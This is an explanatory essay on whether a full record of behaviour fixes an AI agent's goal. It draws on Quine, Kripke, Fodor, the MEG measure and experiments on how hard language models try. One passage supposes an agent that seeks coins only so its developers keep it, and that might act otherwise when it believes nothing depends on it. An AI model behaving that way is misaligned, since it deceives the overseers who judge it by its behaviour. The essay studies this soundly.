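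If a competent agent heads for the ball all 20 times, it isn't seeking coins of every colour. It may be seeking yellow things, or balls of any colour as well as yellow coins. It may also want only yellow coins, in which case neither object is of use to it and it could head for either. To be sure of separating two goals, the experimenter needs an input on which no action is best for both. For example, the experimenter could put the agent in cell 3, a yellow coin in cell 1 and a yellow ball in cell 4. An agent that wants only yellow coins has to go left, while one that likes all yellow things equally will go right, because the ball is closer.

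An input space can include situations that never arise in practice. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the example of a five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A novice and an expert both believe that all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels and vice versa. If they saw a coin with the head on the front but something else on the back, the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert would conclude that the coin was a fake. The novice is therefore disposed to apply "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" differently, and the expert is not, even if neither ever sees such a coin.

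### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine argued in 1960 that even a complete record of what people would say doesn't determine what their words refer to. He imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist tentatively writes down "rabbit". The linguist tests this guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. The linguist also has to guess which words mean yes and no, perhaps by repeating the speaker's own statements and noting which word the speaker usually answers with.

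Quine then allowed the linguist far more data than anyone could collect. He defined the "stimulus meaning" of a sentence as all the patterns of stimulation that would prompt a speaker to agree or disagree with it, keeping the two sets separate, which amounts to a complete behavioural record for one question. If the record for "Gavagai?" exactly matches an English speaker's record for "Rabbit?", the linguist can safely translate the whole sentence as saying that a rabbit is there. But the word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to parts still attached to rabbits. Wherever one of these is present, the others are too, and anyone who points at one points at all of them.

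The linguist could point first to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean a whole rabbit, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist has also had to translate the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would also say yes if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Quine argued that translators can always compensate for an odd translation of one word by adjusting others. Two complete translation manuals could then fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other.

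Quine's "gavagai" argument is against inferring a description of behaviour from the whole of that behaviour. More questions would not help, because Quine assumes the linguist already has the answers to every possible question about "gavagai". He also excludes evidence from inside the speaker's head, even if someone could get it, because he is interested in the usage that speakers share.

Other philosophers have tried to show that the odd translations don't fit all the data. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) mentions counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Fodor, as well as later attempts to patch the argument. Compound phrases are one problem for the odd translations. Suppose the speakers have a word that we translate as "white", and never say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" meant an attached rabbit part, the foot would be a white gavagai. A translator could reply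 that the first word really means "part of a white animal", but then the word must mean something else when the speakers use it of clouds and houses. Such repairs may always be possible, but they make the translation more complicated.

The philosopher David Lewis offered a more general reply. He held that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that they mark real similarities between things, and that the best interpretation of a speaker favours natural properties where it can. Whole rabbits would therefore be a better meaning than attached parts of rabbits. Lewis thought naturalness was part of what makes an interpretation correct, as well as a convenient rule for choosing one. An observer still can't confirm this from the record of behaviour, and Quine thought that a linguist who settles on "rabbit" is just assuming the speakers are enough like us to have a short word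 for rabbits and none for their parts.

Naturalness might help to exclude "seek attached parts of coins" as an account of the corridor agent, but it is less clear how to use it to decide between coins and yellow things. Coins are a human institution, whereas a simple visual system can respond directly to colour. Favouring natural properties might therefore lead us to choose yellow things, even if the agent's designers had coins in mind. A learned system might also respond to some pattern that has no name in any human language.

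### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's puzzle, from his 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, starts with sums that a person has never done. In Verheggen's version, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, you have only added numbers smaller than 57 and are now asked for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic asks how you know that in the past you meant plus by "+" rather than quus, a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5.

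Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so your past answers can't distinguish them. At this stage, the sceptic is attacking the inference from tested inputs to untested ones. The new answer, 125, doesn't prove that you meant plus, because the sceptic can say that you meant quus all along and made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the puzzle as a challenge to the idea that there are facts about the contents of thoughts, as well as the meanings of words. The contents of thoughts would include the contents of goals.

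An obvious response is that you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. What you meant would then depend on the complete behavioural record, meaning all the answers you would give and not just the ones you have given. Kripke objects to the second inference, from the record to the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups his objections under finitude, systematic errors and normativity.

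The finitude objection is that your dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so there is no answer you would give. A function that matches addition up to that length and gives 5 for anything longer fits all your dispositions. Similarly, if a calculator accepts only eight digits, its outputs on every possible input fit both addition and a function that differs from addition only for longer numbers. Someone who never needs longer numbers can ignore the difference, but it matters to an engineer who wants to say what the calculator would do with a bigger screen.

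The objection from error is closer to the problem of separating planners from rewards. Suppose a schoolboy always forgets to carry. Asked for 68 + 57, he adds 8 and 7 and writes 5, then adds 6 and 5 and writes 11, so he answers 115. If his dispositions determined what he meant by "+", 115 would be the right answer to the question as he understood it, and he could never make a systematic mistake. We would rather say that he means addition and keeps getting it wrong.

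Kripke's third objection is that a disposition is only a fact about what you will answer, whereas meaning addition by "+" implies that you ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Similarly, an agent that wants the coin and walks away from it has fallen short of its goal, but a record of its behaviour contains only its steps. An observer needs a standard to judge any of those steps a failure.

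Defenders of dispositions usually reply that the relevant ones are those a person would have under ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention, when the schoolboy would presumably remember to carry. But it is hard to specify these conditions without assuming the answer. If "ideal" means "such that he gives the correct sum", the account is circular, and if it means "with a much larger brain", nobody knows what he would say.

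A more promising version relies on simple steps. To add two numbers of any length, a person only needs to be able to add two digits and a carried 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Someone disposed to handle all 200 correctly, and to move from one column to the next, has in a sense mastered every sum. Computing quus requires an extra check on whether either number has reached 57. This version greatly reduces the finitude problem, but it leaves open what happens after more columns than anyone could get through, and people can make systematic mistakes even in the simple steps.

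Ideal conditions are also hard to specify for a learned agent. The corridor agent that always goes right might turn left for coins after more training with coins on that side. Its goal could have been the coin all along, and it has now learned how to get it, or the training could have given it a new goal.

*The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* (Kowalenko, 2003) compares choosing between plus and quus to choosing a curve through a set of points, a choice that seems to depend on unstated limits on the curves we consider. In these terms, the sceptic has added quus to the hypothesis class. Without it, the same answers would have identified addition. Lewis's notion of naturalness could justify leaving quus out, since quus changes at 57 for no apparent reason.

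### Flies and pellets

A frog snaps at flies that pass in front of it, and also at small pellets from an air gun. Bergman lists several things that the frog's inner state might represent when it snaps at a pellet, including a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the frog's target is flies, but a success if its target is small, dark, moving objects.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the name to Fodor's work in 1984. The problem arises for anyone who says that a mental state is about whatever causes it. If a blow to the head can also cause the thought of a dog, they must explain why the thought is about dogs and not about "dogs or blows to the head". Likewise, the frog's target could be "flies or pellets".

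An observer who has seen the frog only with flies doesn't know how it will react to pellets. Testing it with pellets shows that it snaps at both, but doesn't identify its target, because the frog may want flies and be unable to tell them from pellets. Widening the input space separated coins from yellow things because the experimenter assumed that the agent could recognise both. Without an assumption like this, even a new input on which two goals call for different actions may not show which goal the agent has, because the observer can still explain the action as an error.

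The usual reply relies on the history of selection, which no behavioural record contains. Frogs that snapped at flies were better fed and left more offspring. Pellets gave no nourishment, so the snapping is for catching flies, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake.

Fodor argues that the frog's evolutionary history can't tell us which goal it has, because selection, like behaviour, doesn't distinguish between goals that coincide. In the frog's natural surroundings, the small black dots were flies. A frog that snapped at black dots caught as many flies as one that snapped at flies, so it was just as likely to survive. If evolution selected a mechanism that catches flies, it also selected one that catches black dots. To say which it was selected for, we would have to know how selection would have gone if most of the dots had been pellets, and Fodor denies that natural selection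 can settle that.

He contrasts natural selection, which has no intentions, with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for sale. Even if the flowers that sell best always have elaborate roots, she selects them for their price, not their roots, because price is what she has in mind. Her intention also determines which flowers she would keep if the best-selling ones had short roots.

Many philosophers respond with Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* things and selection *for* a property. In his example, a toy lets only small balls drop through its holes. If all the small balls are green, there is selection of green balls but selection for being small, because their size gets them through. Similarly, flies helped frogs survive because they were food, not because they were black. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes this as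 the most common reply, but notes that Goode and Griffiths had seriously challenged it. The frog's brain state made it flick its tongue at small dark moving things, which caught flies, fed the frog and helped it reproduce. Every link contributed to the frog's success, so a causal history may exclude accidental features and still leave several candidates.

Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, argues that a state counts as the solution to a problem of selection only under particular descriptions. A frog needs to get enough food, and "detects prey" describes a solution to that problem in a way that "detects black dots" doesn't. He adds that foraging theory, which studies how animals feed, could not state its generalisations if every coextensive description were equally good. This gives biologists a reason to prefer one description, but it helps less in choosing between "prey" and "flying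 insect". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists those two, along with "small target" and "black dot", as candidates for what certain neurons represent, and says we are reluctant to accept that all of them could be right at once. Another option is to combine several candidates into a single content instead of choosing between them.

The developers of the corridor agent resemble Fodor's grandmother because they can say that they rewarded it for finding coins and not for finding yellow things. But the training algorithm received only the rewards, which were the same for both. Even if the developers' intention determines what they were selecting for, the agent may not have that goal.

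### The coin as a means

Two agents can also seek the same coin for different reasons. Suppose one values the coin itself, while the other values only a prize, also worth 1, that always arrives one step after the agent reaches the coin. If the agent is in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 4, the first agent gets a value of 0.9 from going right and 0.729 from going left first. For the second, the extra step multiplies these values by 0.9, giving 0.81 and about 0.656. The delay scales the values in the same way on all 20 inputs, so the order of the options never changes and the two agents always act alike.

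An experimenter can test whether an agent values the coin or the prize by breaking the connection between them, for example by putting a coin that brings no prize on one side of the agent and the prize alone on the other. The experimenter must also make sure the agent knows about the change, because an agent that wants the prize but thinks the coin still brings it may go for the coin, just as an agent that values coins would.

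Fodor raises a similar question about parents. Some might care about their children's welfare for its own sake, while others might care only about spreading their genes. Both would normally feed and protect their children, but they might behave differently from each other if they discovered that a hospital had given them someone else's baby. Fodor points out that we could find out which attitude evolution favours if genes had preferences, but they don't.

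An agent could also collect coins only because its developers keep the agents that do. On every input where being kept depends on collecting coins, it would act like an agent that values them. The two could differ only on inputs where the first agent believes nothing depends on its collecting the coin. If the input space contains no such inputs, even a complete record of behaviour can't distinguish the two agents.

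### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what it would take to establish that a mouse in a maze wants cheese. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or to claim it and eat it later. It might want only some of the ingredients, or it might want to stave off hunger, with cheese as a means. They note that a tennis player, similarly, may want to win or to win by a certain margin.

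Each of these questions suggests an experiment. A researcher could swap the piece of cheese for another, or feed the mouse before the trial. If each of ten details may or may not be part of the goal, there are 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the goal, and ten well-chosen experiments could in principle identify the right one. But there is no limit to the number of details. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, more generally, how we can distinguish a goal that is a state of the world described by propositions p1 to pn from the goal described by the same propositions and one more. In the corridor, the extra proposition could be that the corridor has five cells. This is true on every input, so "reach the coin" and "reach the coin in a five-cell corridor" are coextensive.

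The problem also affects attempts to measure how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and colleagues define a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this definition. Two goals that call for the same actions on every input lead to the same predictions, so they must get the same score.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that the right description of the mouse's goal is the one encoded inside it. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, it could still be directed towards cheese, because an agent's surroundings partly determine its goal. Someone who equates a goal with a represented objective would instead say that this mouse seeks yellow things, which in its maze happen to be cheese.

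Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The problem of detail alone doesn't establish this. Their conclusion also depends partly on whether there is a fact about which description is right. A mouse that always picks cheese over chalk doesn't want chalk more, however many ways there are to refine "cheese". People also leave such details open when they talk about each other's goals. Someone who wants a cup of tea may never have considered whether it has to be in a china cup, so there may be no such detail for an experiment to find.

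### Counterfeits and triangles

Quine insisted that stimulations, not rabbits, prompt a speaker to say "gavagai", since a good enough counterfeit rabbit would produce the same stimulation. The rows of a behavioural record are likewise inputs to the system. If a replica coin looks exactly like a real one to the corridor agent, both give the same row, so it might seem that no experiment could show whether the agent's goal is real coins or things that look like them.

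An experimenter can still tell the two goals apart if the agent has a way to find out which coin is real. Suppose the agent is in cell 3, with a real coin at one end of the corridor and a replica at the other, and knows that each is equally likely to be the real one. Reaching either ends the round. A detector in cell 3 takes one step to use and shows which coin is real. An agent that wants a real coin uses the detector, because doing so is worth 0.81, while choosing at random is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An agent that is satisfied with anything that looks like a coin sets off at once, because it gets 0.9 that way and only 0.81 if it stops to check.

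Widening the input space can separate two goals if it adds a situation in which they call for different actions, and the agent can tell that it is in that situation or has a reason to find out. If no such situation is possible, no experiment can separate the goals this way. For example, an agent that sorts cardboard triangles and keeps those with three equal sides might have the goal "keep equal-sided shapes" or "keep equal-angled shapes". A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so both goals select the same triangles. An experimenter can separate them by adding a long thin rectangle, which has equal angles but not equal sides. But an agent with the goal "keep equal-sided *triangles*" or "keep equal-angled *triangles*" would reject the rectangle, and no possible shape fits one of these descriptions but not the other.

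## Whether a goal is anything beyond a pattern in behaviour

An observer could know everything the corridor agent would do and still not know whether its goal is coins or yellow things. The agent may have one of these goals rather than the other, even though its behaviour can't reveal which. Or the question may have no answer, because having a goal just means behaving in a certain way, and both descriptions fit the behaviour equally well. Which view is right depends on what makes it true that a system has a goal.

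### Three accounts of having a goal

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and goals make the best sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett all defended versions of this view. For them, ascribing goals to an agent partly means treating it as mostly reasonable, so nobody could correctly describe an agent as hating coins and always doing what it hates most. On this view, if two interpretations make equally good sense of an agent, there is no fact about which is right. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

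Dennett argued that goals are real patterns, because someone who ignored them would miss something. He imagined Martians who can predict everything on Earth by calculating how particles move. They foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker who phones in an order for shares, but they don't realise that countless other movements, by the broker or someone else, would have placed the same order. Anyone who knows what the broker wants can see this without knowing anything about the broker's brain.

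Realists about represented objectives hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and helps cause its actions. Their best argument is that a goal should explain behaviour, and a pattern can't explain itself. On this view, "it wants the coin" identifies a cause of the corridor agent's 20 moves if the agent stores the coin's cell as its target, and otherwise only summarises them.

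*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates the difference between behaviour and mechanism with two kinds of automaton, a simple computing machine. A deterministic automaton has only one possible next state for a given input, while a non-deterministic one can have several. A deterministic machine can emulate a non-deterministic one, so it can behave non-deterministically even though its mechanism is deterministic. Likewise, a system might be goal-directed only in its behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that merely appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about their goals.

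It is unclear what a realist should count as a representation. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues of mice that had learned tasks with several steps. The mice's brains encoded their progress through each task, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. A realist could reply that progress is always towards something, so the goal is represented in another form.

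Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that purposes come from a history of selection. Their selected-effect theories are mainly about functions and the contents of mental states, but they extend naturally to goals. Learning can take the place of natural selection, so a trained system's goal would be the effect that training rewarded. The main attraction of this account is that history provides a standard for judging some of an agent's steps as mistakes, which a behavioural record lacks.

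In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama instead look for that standard in how a living thing keeps itself going in the present. Biologists also ask more than one question about goals. Okasha separates the old debate about why living things in general seem to aim at ends from a debate about which animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour.

### A lookup table and an accidental duplicate

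The three accounts differ on two imaginary systems. One is a 20-entry table that sends the corridor agent towards the coin on every input. The other is a file that random disk errors have turned into an exact copy of a trained coin-seeking network.

| Account | Lookup table | Accidental duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism, going by behaviour alone | Wants the coin | Wants the coin |
| Realism about represented objectives | Has no goal | Wants the coin if the original does, unless representation depends on history |
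| Selected-effect theory | Has the goal of reaching the coin if someone kept the table because it does so | Has no goal at first |

Anyone who shares Block's view of his conversational table will find the interpretationist's verdict on the corridor table hard to accept. But not all interpretationists go by behaviour alone. Lewis started from all the physical facts about a person, so he could treat a table differently from a planner. Someone could also say that the only goals involved belong to whoever wrote the table. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines a similar view, that language models are like libraries because they transmit information as photocopiers do, and even their new sentences inherit meaning from human writing. A lookup table is the clearest case of a library in this sense.

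The duplicate is awkward for realists because they need to say what makes a stored number represent the coin. The duplicate also represents the coin if what matters is how the program uses the number, but not if what matters is that training linked the number to coins. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider informational, causal, structural and history-based theories of representation, and look at dispositions to act as well as internal representations.

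Millikan accepted that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions. Davidson, though a leading interpretationist, said much the same of Swampman. He imagined lightning turning a dead tree into this perfect replica of himself. Swampman would talk and write like Davidson, but Davidson thought it couldn't mean anything by its words, because it had no history of learning them.

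An ordinary copy of a trained network differs from the accidental duplicate because someone made it from the original, and it shares the original's history. The duplicate could also acquire a purpose later, without any change in its behaviour, if developers kept it because it fetched coins. Someone who has its weights and only wants to predict where it will go next does not need to know how the file came about. This suggests that a selected function is not the kind of goal observers need for prediction.

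### Every behaviour maximises something

Another objection to interpretationism is that every system has goals if having one only requires behaviour that fits it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) if the outcomes can be whole histories that include the agent's own actions. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It perfectly maximises a utility function that awards 1 for whatever it does.

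Shah was criticising an argument that very capable AI systems must pursue goals. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then for a banana, and then for an apple, which leaves them three pence poorer with the fruit they started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, which rule out circular preferences like these, choose as if maximising expected utility. If capable agents avoid wasting money in this way, it may seem to follow that they have goals.

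But getting an apple after three trades is a different history from having one without trading. Someone who enjoys trading in circles gets what they want, so an observer can't show from their choices alone that they are incoherent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The essay accepts this argument but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

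Training is one possible connection, since training that scores agents on results will tend to weed out those that waste moves going round in circles. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to care about results. But it relies on knowing how the agents were produced, so it doesn't refute Shah's narrower claim.

Interpretationists can answer the triviality objection by counting only goals that compress or predict behaviour. The twitching creature's utility function is as long as a list of its twitches, and nobody can write it down without already knowing them. A coin-seeker's goal does compress its behaviour if the world is large enough. In the five-cell corridor, the list of moves takes only 20 bits, which is shorter than any sentence about coins. In a corridor with 1,000 cells, the list takes 999,000 bits, while "move towards the coin" stays the same length.

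### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this reply quantitative, building explicitly on Dennett. In its simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The behaviour to expect from a mouse that wants cheese depends on how competent the mouse is, so the paper allows for every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, it takes the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids adding any other assumptions. In this example, a mouse following any one of these policies goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability.

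They then find the policy that best predicts the real mouse. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The policy's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction of 50% each way would score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, with respect to cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 and one that moves at random scores 0. Knowing the goal lets an observer compress a record of the mouse's choices by one bit per choice for the perfect mouse, and by about 0.28 bits for the 80% mouse.

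Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, since the best-fitting policy stays the same. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a goal it consistently acts against predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

The observer has to choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and can avoid trivial goals by leaving out the system's own actions. The twitching creature then scores 0 if its movements affect nothing else. If the observer includes actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to them. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions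 as another way to exclude trivial goals.

The score also depends on which inputs the observer includes. Suppose each input gives the corridor agent, which always goes right, a single choice between moving towards the coin and moving away from it. On the four training inputs, it always moves towards the coin and gets the maximum score of 0.69. On all 20 inputs, weighted equally, the same agent moves towards the coin ten times and away ten times, so no level of competence at seeking the coin predicts its choices better than chance, and it scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues warn that even two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

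MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. The more often an agent acted at random, the lower its score. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. Agents that acted optimally got lower scores for the true goal as the target grew, because success was weaker evidence that they were trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the agents' behaviour. The agents always went to the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted their behaviour better than the goal they had actually optimised.

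A high score also doesn't show whether an agent values a result for its own sake or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a result only through an intermediate step, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the result. An agent that seeks the coin only for a later prize will therefore score at least as high for the coin as for the prize. This property is useful when researchers can't wait to observe an agent's long-term effects.

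### Mice with nothing to choose between

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on three unusual cases. In the first, the grid has no cheese, so every route is equally good and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any cheese-seeker. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is also the best available. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They worry that a definition based on optimal behaviour will count all of these as goal-directed.

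MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that, on their measure, a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. This covers the missing cheese and the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG is 0 when there is no cheese, but object that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. They are less sure about the black hole, because the answer depends on what counts as affecting utility. If utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, both directions have the same utility, so every level of competence predicts 50% each way and the score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0. If the observer gives more utility to falling in from the left, the mouse can get a positive score, but its choice of direction then affects utility.

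The best defence of MEG is that it measures evidence for a goal, which would make the three cases poor experiments rather than counterexamples. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean the system has none. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may still want cheese, and an observer can find out by adding some, whereas a stone will score 0 in every grid.

In a fourth, harder case, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to see what the other does. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be trying to mislead its rival. The second mouse has to guess what the first is thinking about the second, and so on. To predict either mouse from its goal, the observer needs a theory of how each reasons about the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

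Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about objective measurement also draw on Dennett's approach, which allows several interpretations to be equally valid if they all predict successfully. In their view, the score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. That is a fair description of MEG, but once an observer has chosen the variables and inputs, other people can check the score, and the observer's wishes can't make a randomly wandering mouse look like it is seeking cheese.

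### Able but unwilling

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying very hard. MEG gives both kinds of failure a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by asking how much of its ability a model uses. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance).

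Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. If random choices give an average of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm, then its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

It is difficult to work out what a model's abilities would allow, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the models on each part separately. Their simulated world has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but every measurement has a random error of around 10%. To test how well a model measures, they asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its error. They then simulated a model that makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and stacks them. The average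 height of the simulated towers shows how tall a tower the real model could have built.

In a second task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires thinking of possible arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best. In a third, it also had to build the towers while the program sometimes replaced its actions with random ones or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

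Most of the models did worse than their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower.

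The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Most also kept that order in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling, although the Gemini models did not. This suggests the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it close to its full ability. These are old models, and the experiments don't show how hard current ones try.

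The calculation assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones, and know how to combine the parts. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, sometimes after a hint. They also found that the length of the text didn't explain the drop in performance. But a low score shows only that a model isn't fully pursuing the goal in its instructions. If training also taught it to keep its answers short, it may be pursuing a different goal very effectively. The method still relies entirely on behaviour, since it infers abilities from behaviour on other tasks. It avoids some of the ambiguity between goals and errors by assuming where a model's errors will show up.

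False beliefs can also make a goal-directed system look aimless. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's representation of a grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, so many of the model's failures might have been sensible moves toward a goal that it had represented in the wrong place. However, some moves would fit a mistaken map by chance, and overall the reconstructed grids predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grids did. Changing the model's activity in a single layer did not change its moves, so it remains unclear whether the map influences them.

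Arghal and colleagues also found signs of a goal that the model had not been given. When they left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An interpretationist could say that the model has a weak desire for keys. A realist would want to know whether anything inside the model represents getting a key as a goal, or whether the word "key" just makes moves in that direction more likely.

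### If the record covers every input the system will meet

Suppose a developer knows how a system will respond to every input it will ever receive, and all the responses are acceptable. AI researchers disagree about whether the system could still be misaligned, meaning, roughly, that it doesn't share its developers' goals. Some hold that alignment depends only on the mapping from inputs to outputs.

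Those who see a goal as only a pattern in behaviour can argue that a system affects the world through its outputs, so a bad goal that never changes an output does no harm. Harmful thoughts may even be useful. A chess player considers blunders to avoid them, and a careful planner may have to work out how a plan would hurt someone before rejecting it. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* similarly argues that we really care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous, and that even a definition of goal-directedness based on internal structure would have to pick out structures that produce those behaviours.

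This argument relies on a record that nobody has in advance. To list every input a system will meet, the developer would have to predict its users, the other machines it deals with and the effects of its outputs. Knowing the mechanism can help predict how the system will respond to an input that isn't on the list. For example, it might be hard to tell from a few games whether AlphaGo was searching through future moves, but someone who wanted to predict its move in a strange position would need to know.

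Systems that behave the same way can also respond differently when developers change them. Suppose one corridor agent values coins, while another values whatever its developers reward and believes that they reward reaching coins. Both always head for the coin. If the developers decide to reward reaching a ball instead, the second agent may only need to be told, whereas the first may have to learn a new goal. Similarly, two networks with the same outputs can respond very differently when engineers edit their weights or reuse parts of them in other systems.

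Someone who thinks that only the mapping from inputs to responses matters can reply that these differences are behavioural too. If the inputs include the training signals a system receives, and the responses include what it does afterwards, the two agents have different records. This reply works for retraining, but anyone who makes it must accept that the original record was too small. It works less well for editing, because an entry that begins "if someone changes this weight" already describes the mechanism.

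Moral judgements may depend on the mechanism even if nobody ever changes the system. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. He acts as an honest shopkeeper would, but Kant thought his actions had no moral worth. Someone who cares only about consequences can ignore the shopkeeper's motives, since his customers pay the same either way, but would find it harder to ignore suffering. If one system suffers while it works out its answers and another gives the same answers without suffering, their answers can't show which system is acceptable to run.

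## When a finite set of tests fixes the untested behaviour

A chatbot's developer has a few thousand test results and has to infer how the chatbot will behave on all other inputs. Tests can settle that behaviour only if the developer also knows something about how the system is built or how people will use it.

### Another machine that passes the same tests

Suppose you have a box with a light and two buttons, marked 0 and 1, and you spend an hour pressing the buttons in various orders. Each time, the light is off after you press 0 and on after you press 1. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that another box might do exactly the same unless you pressed 1 four times in a row. Let's say the fourth press turns the light off.

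Both boxes are finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states. The current state and the input together determine the machine's output and its next state. The ordinary box needs two states, one with the light off and one with it on. The trick box can work with four, which record how many times in a row the user has just pressed 1, from zero to three. A fourth press returns it to the first state.

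Someone who presses the buttons at random needs 30 presses on average to get four 1s in a row, so an hour is plenty of time to discover the trick. If the trick took forty 1s in a row, the average would be about 2.2 trillion presses, which would take about 70,000 years at one press per second.

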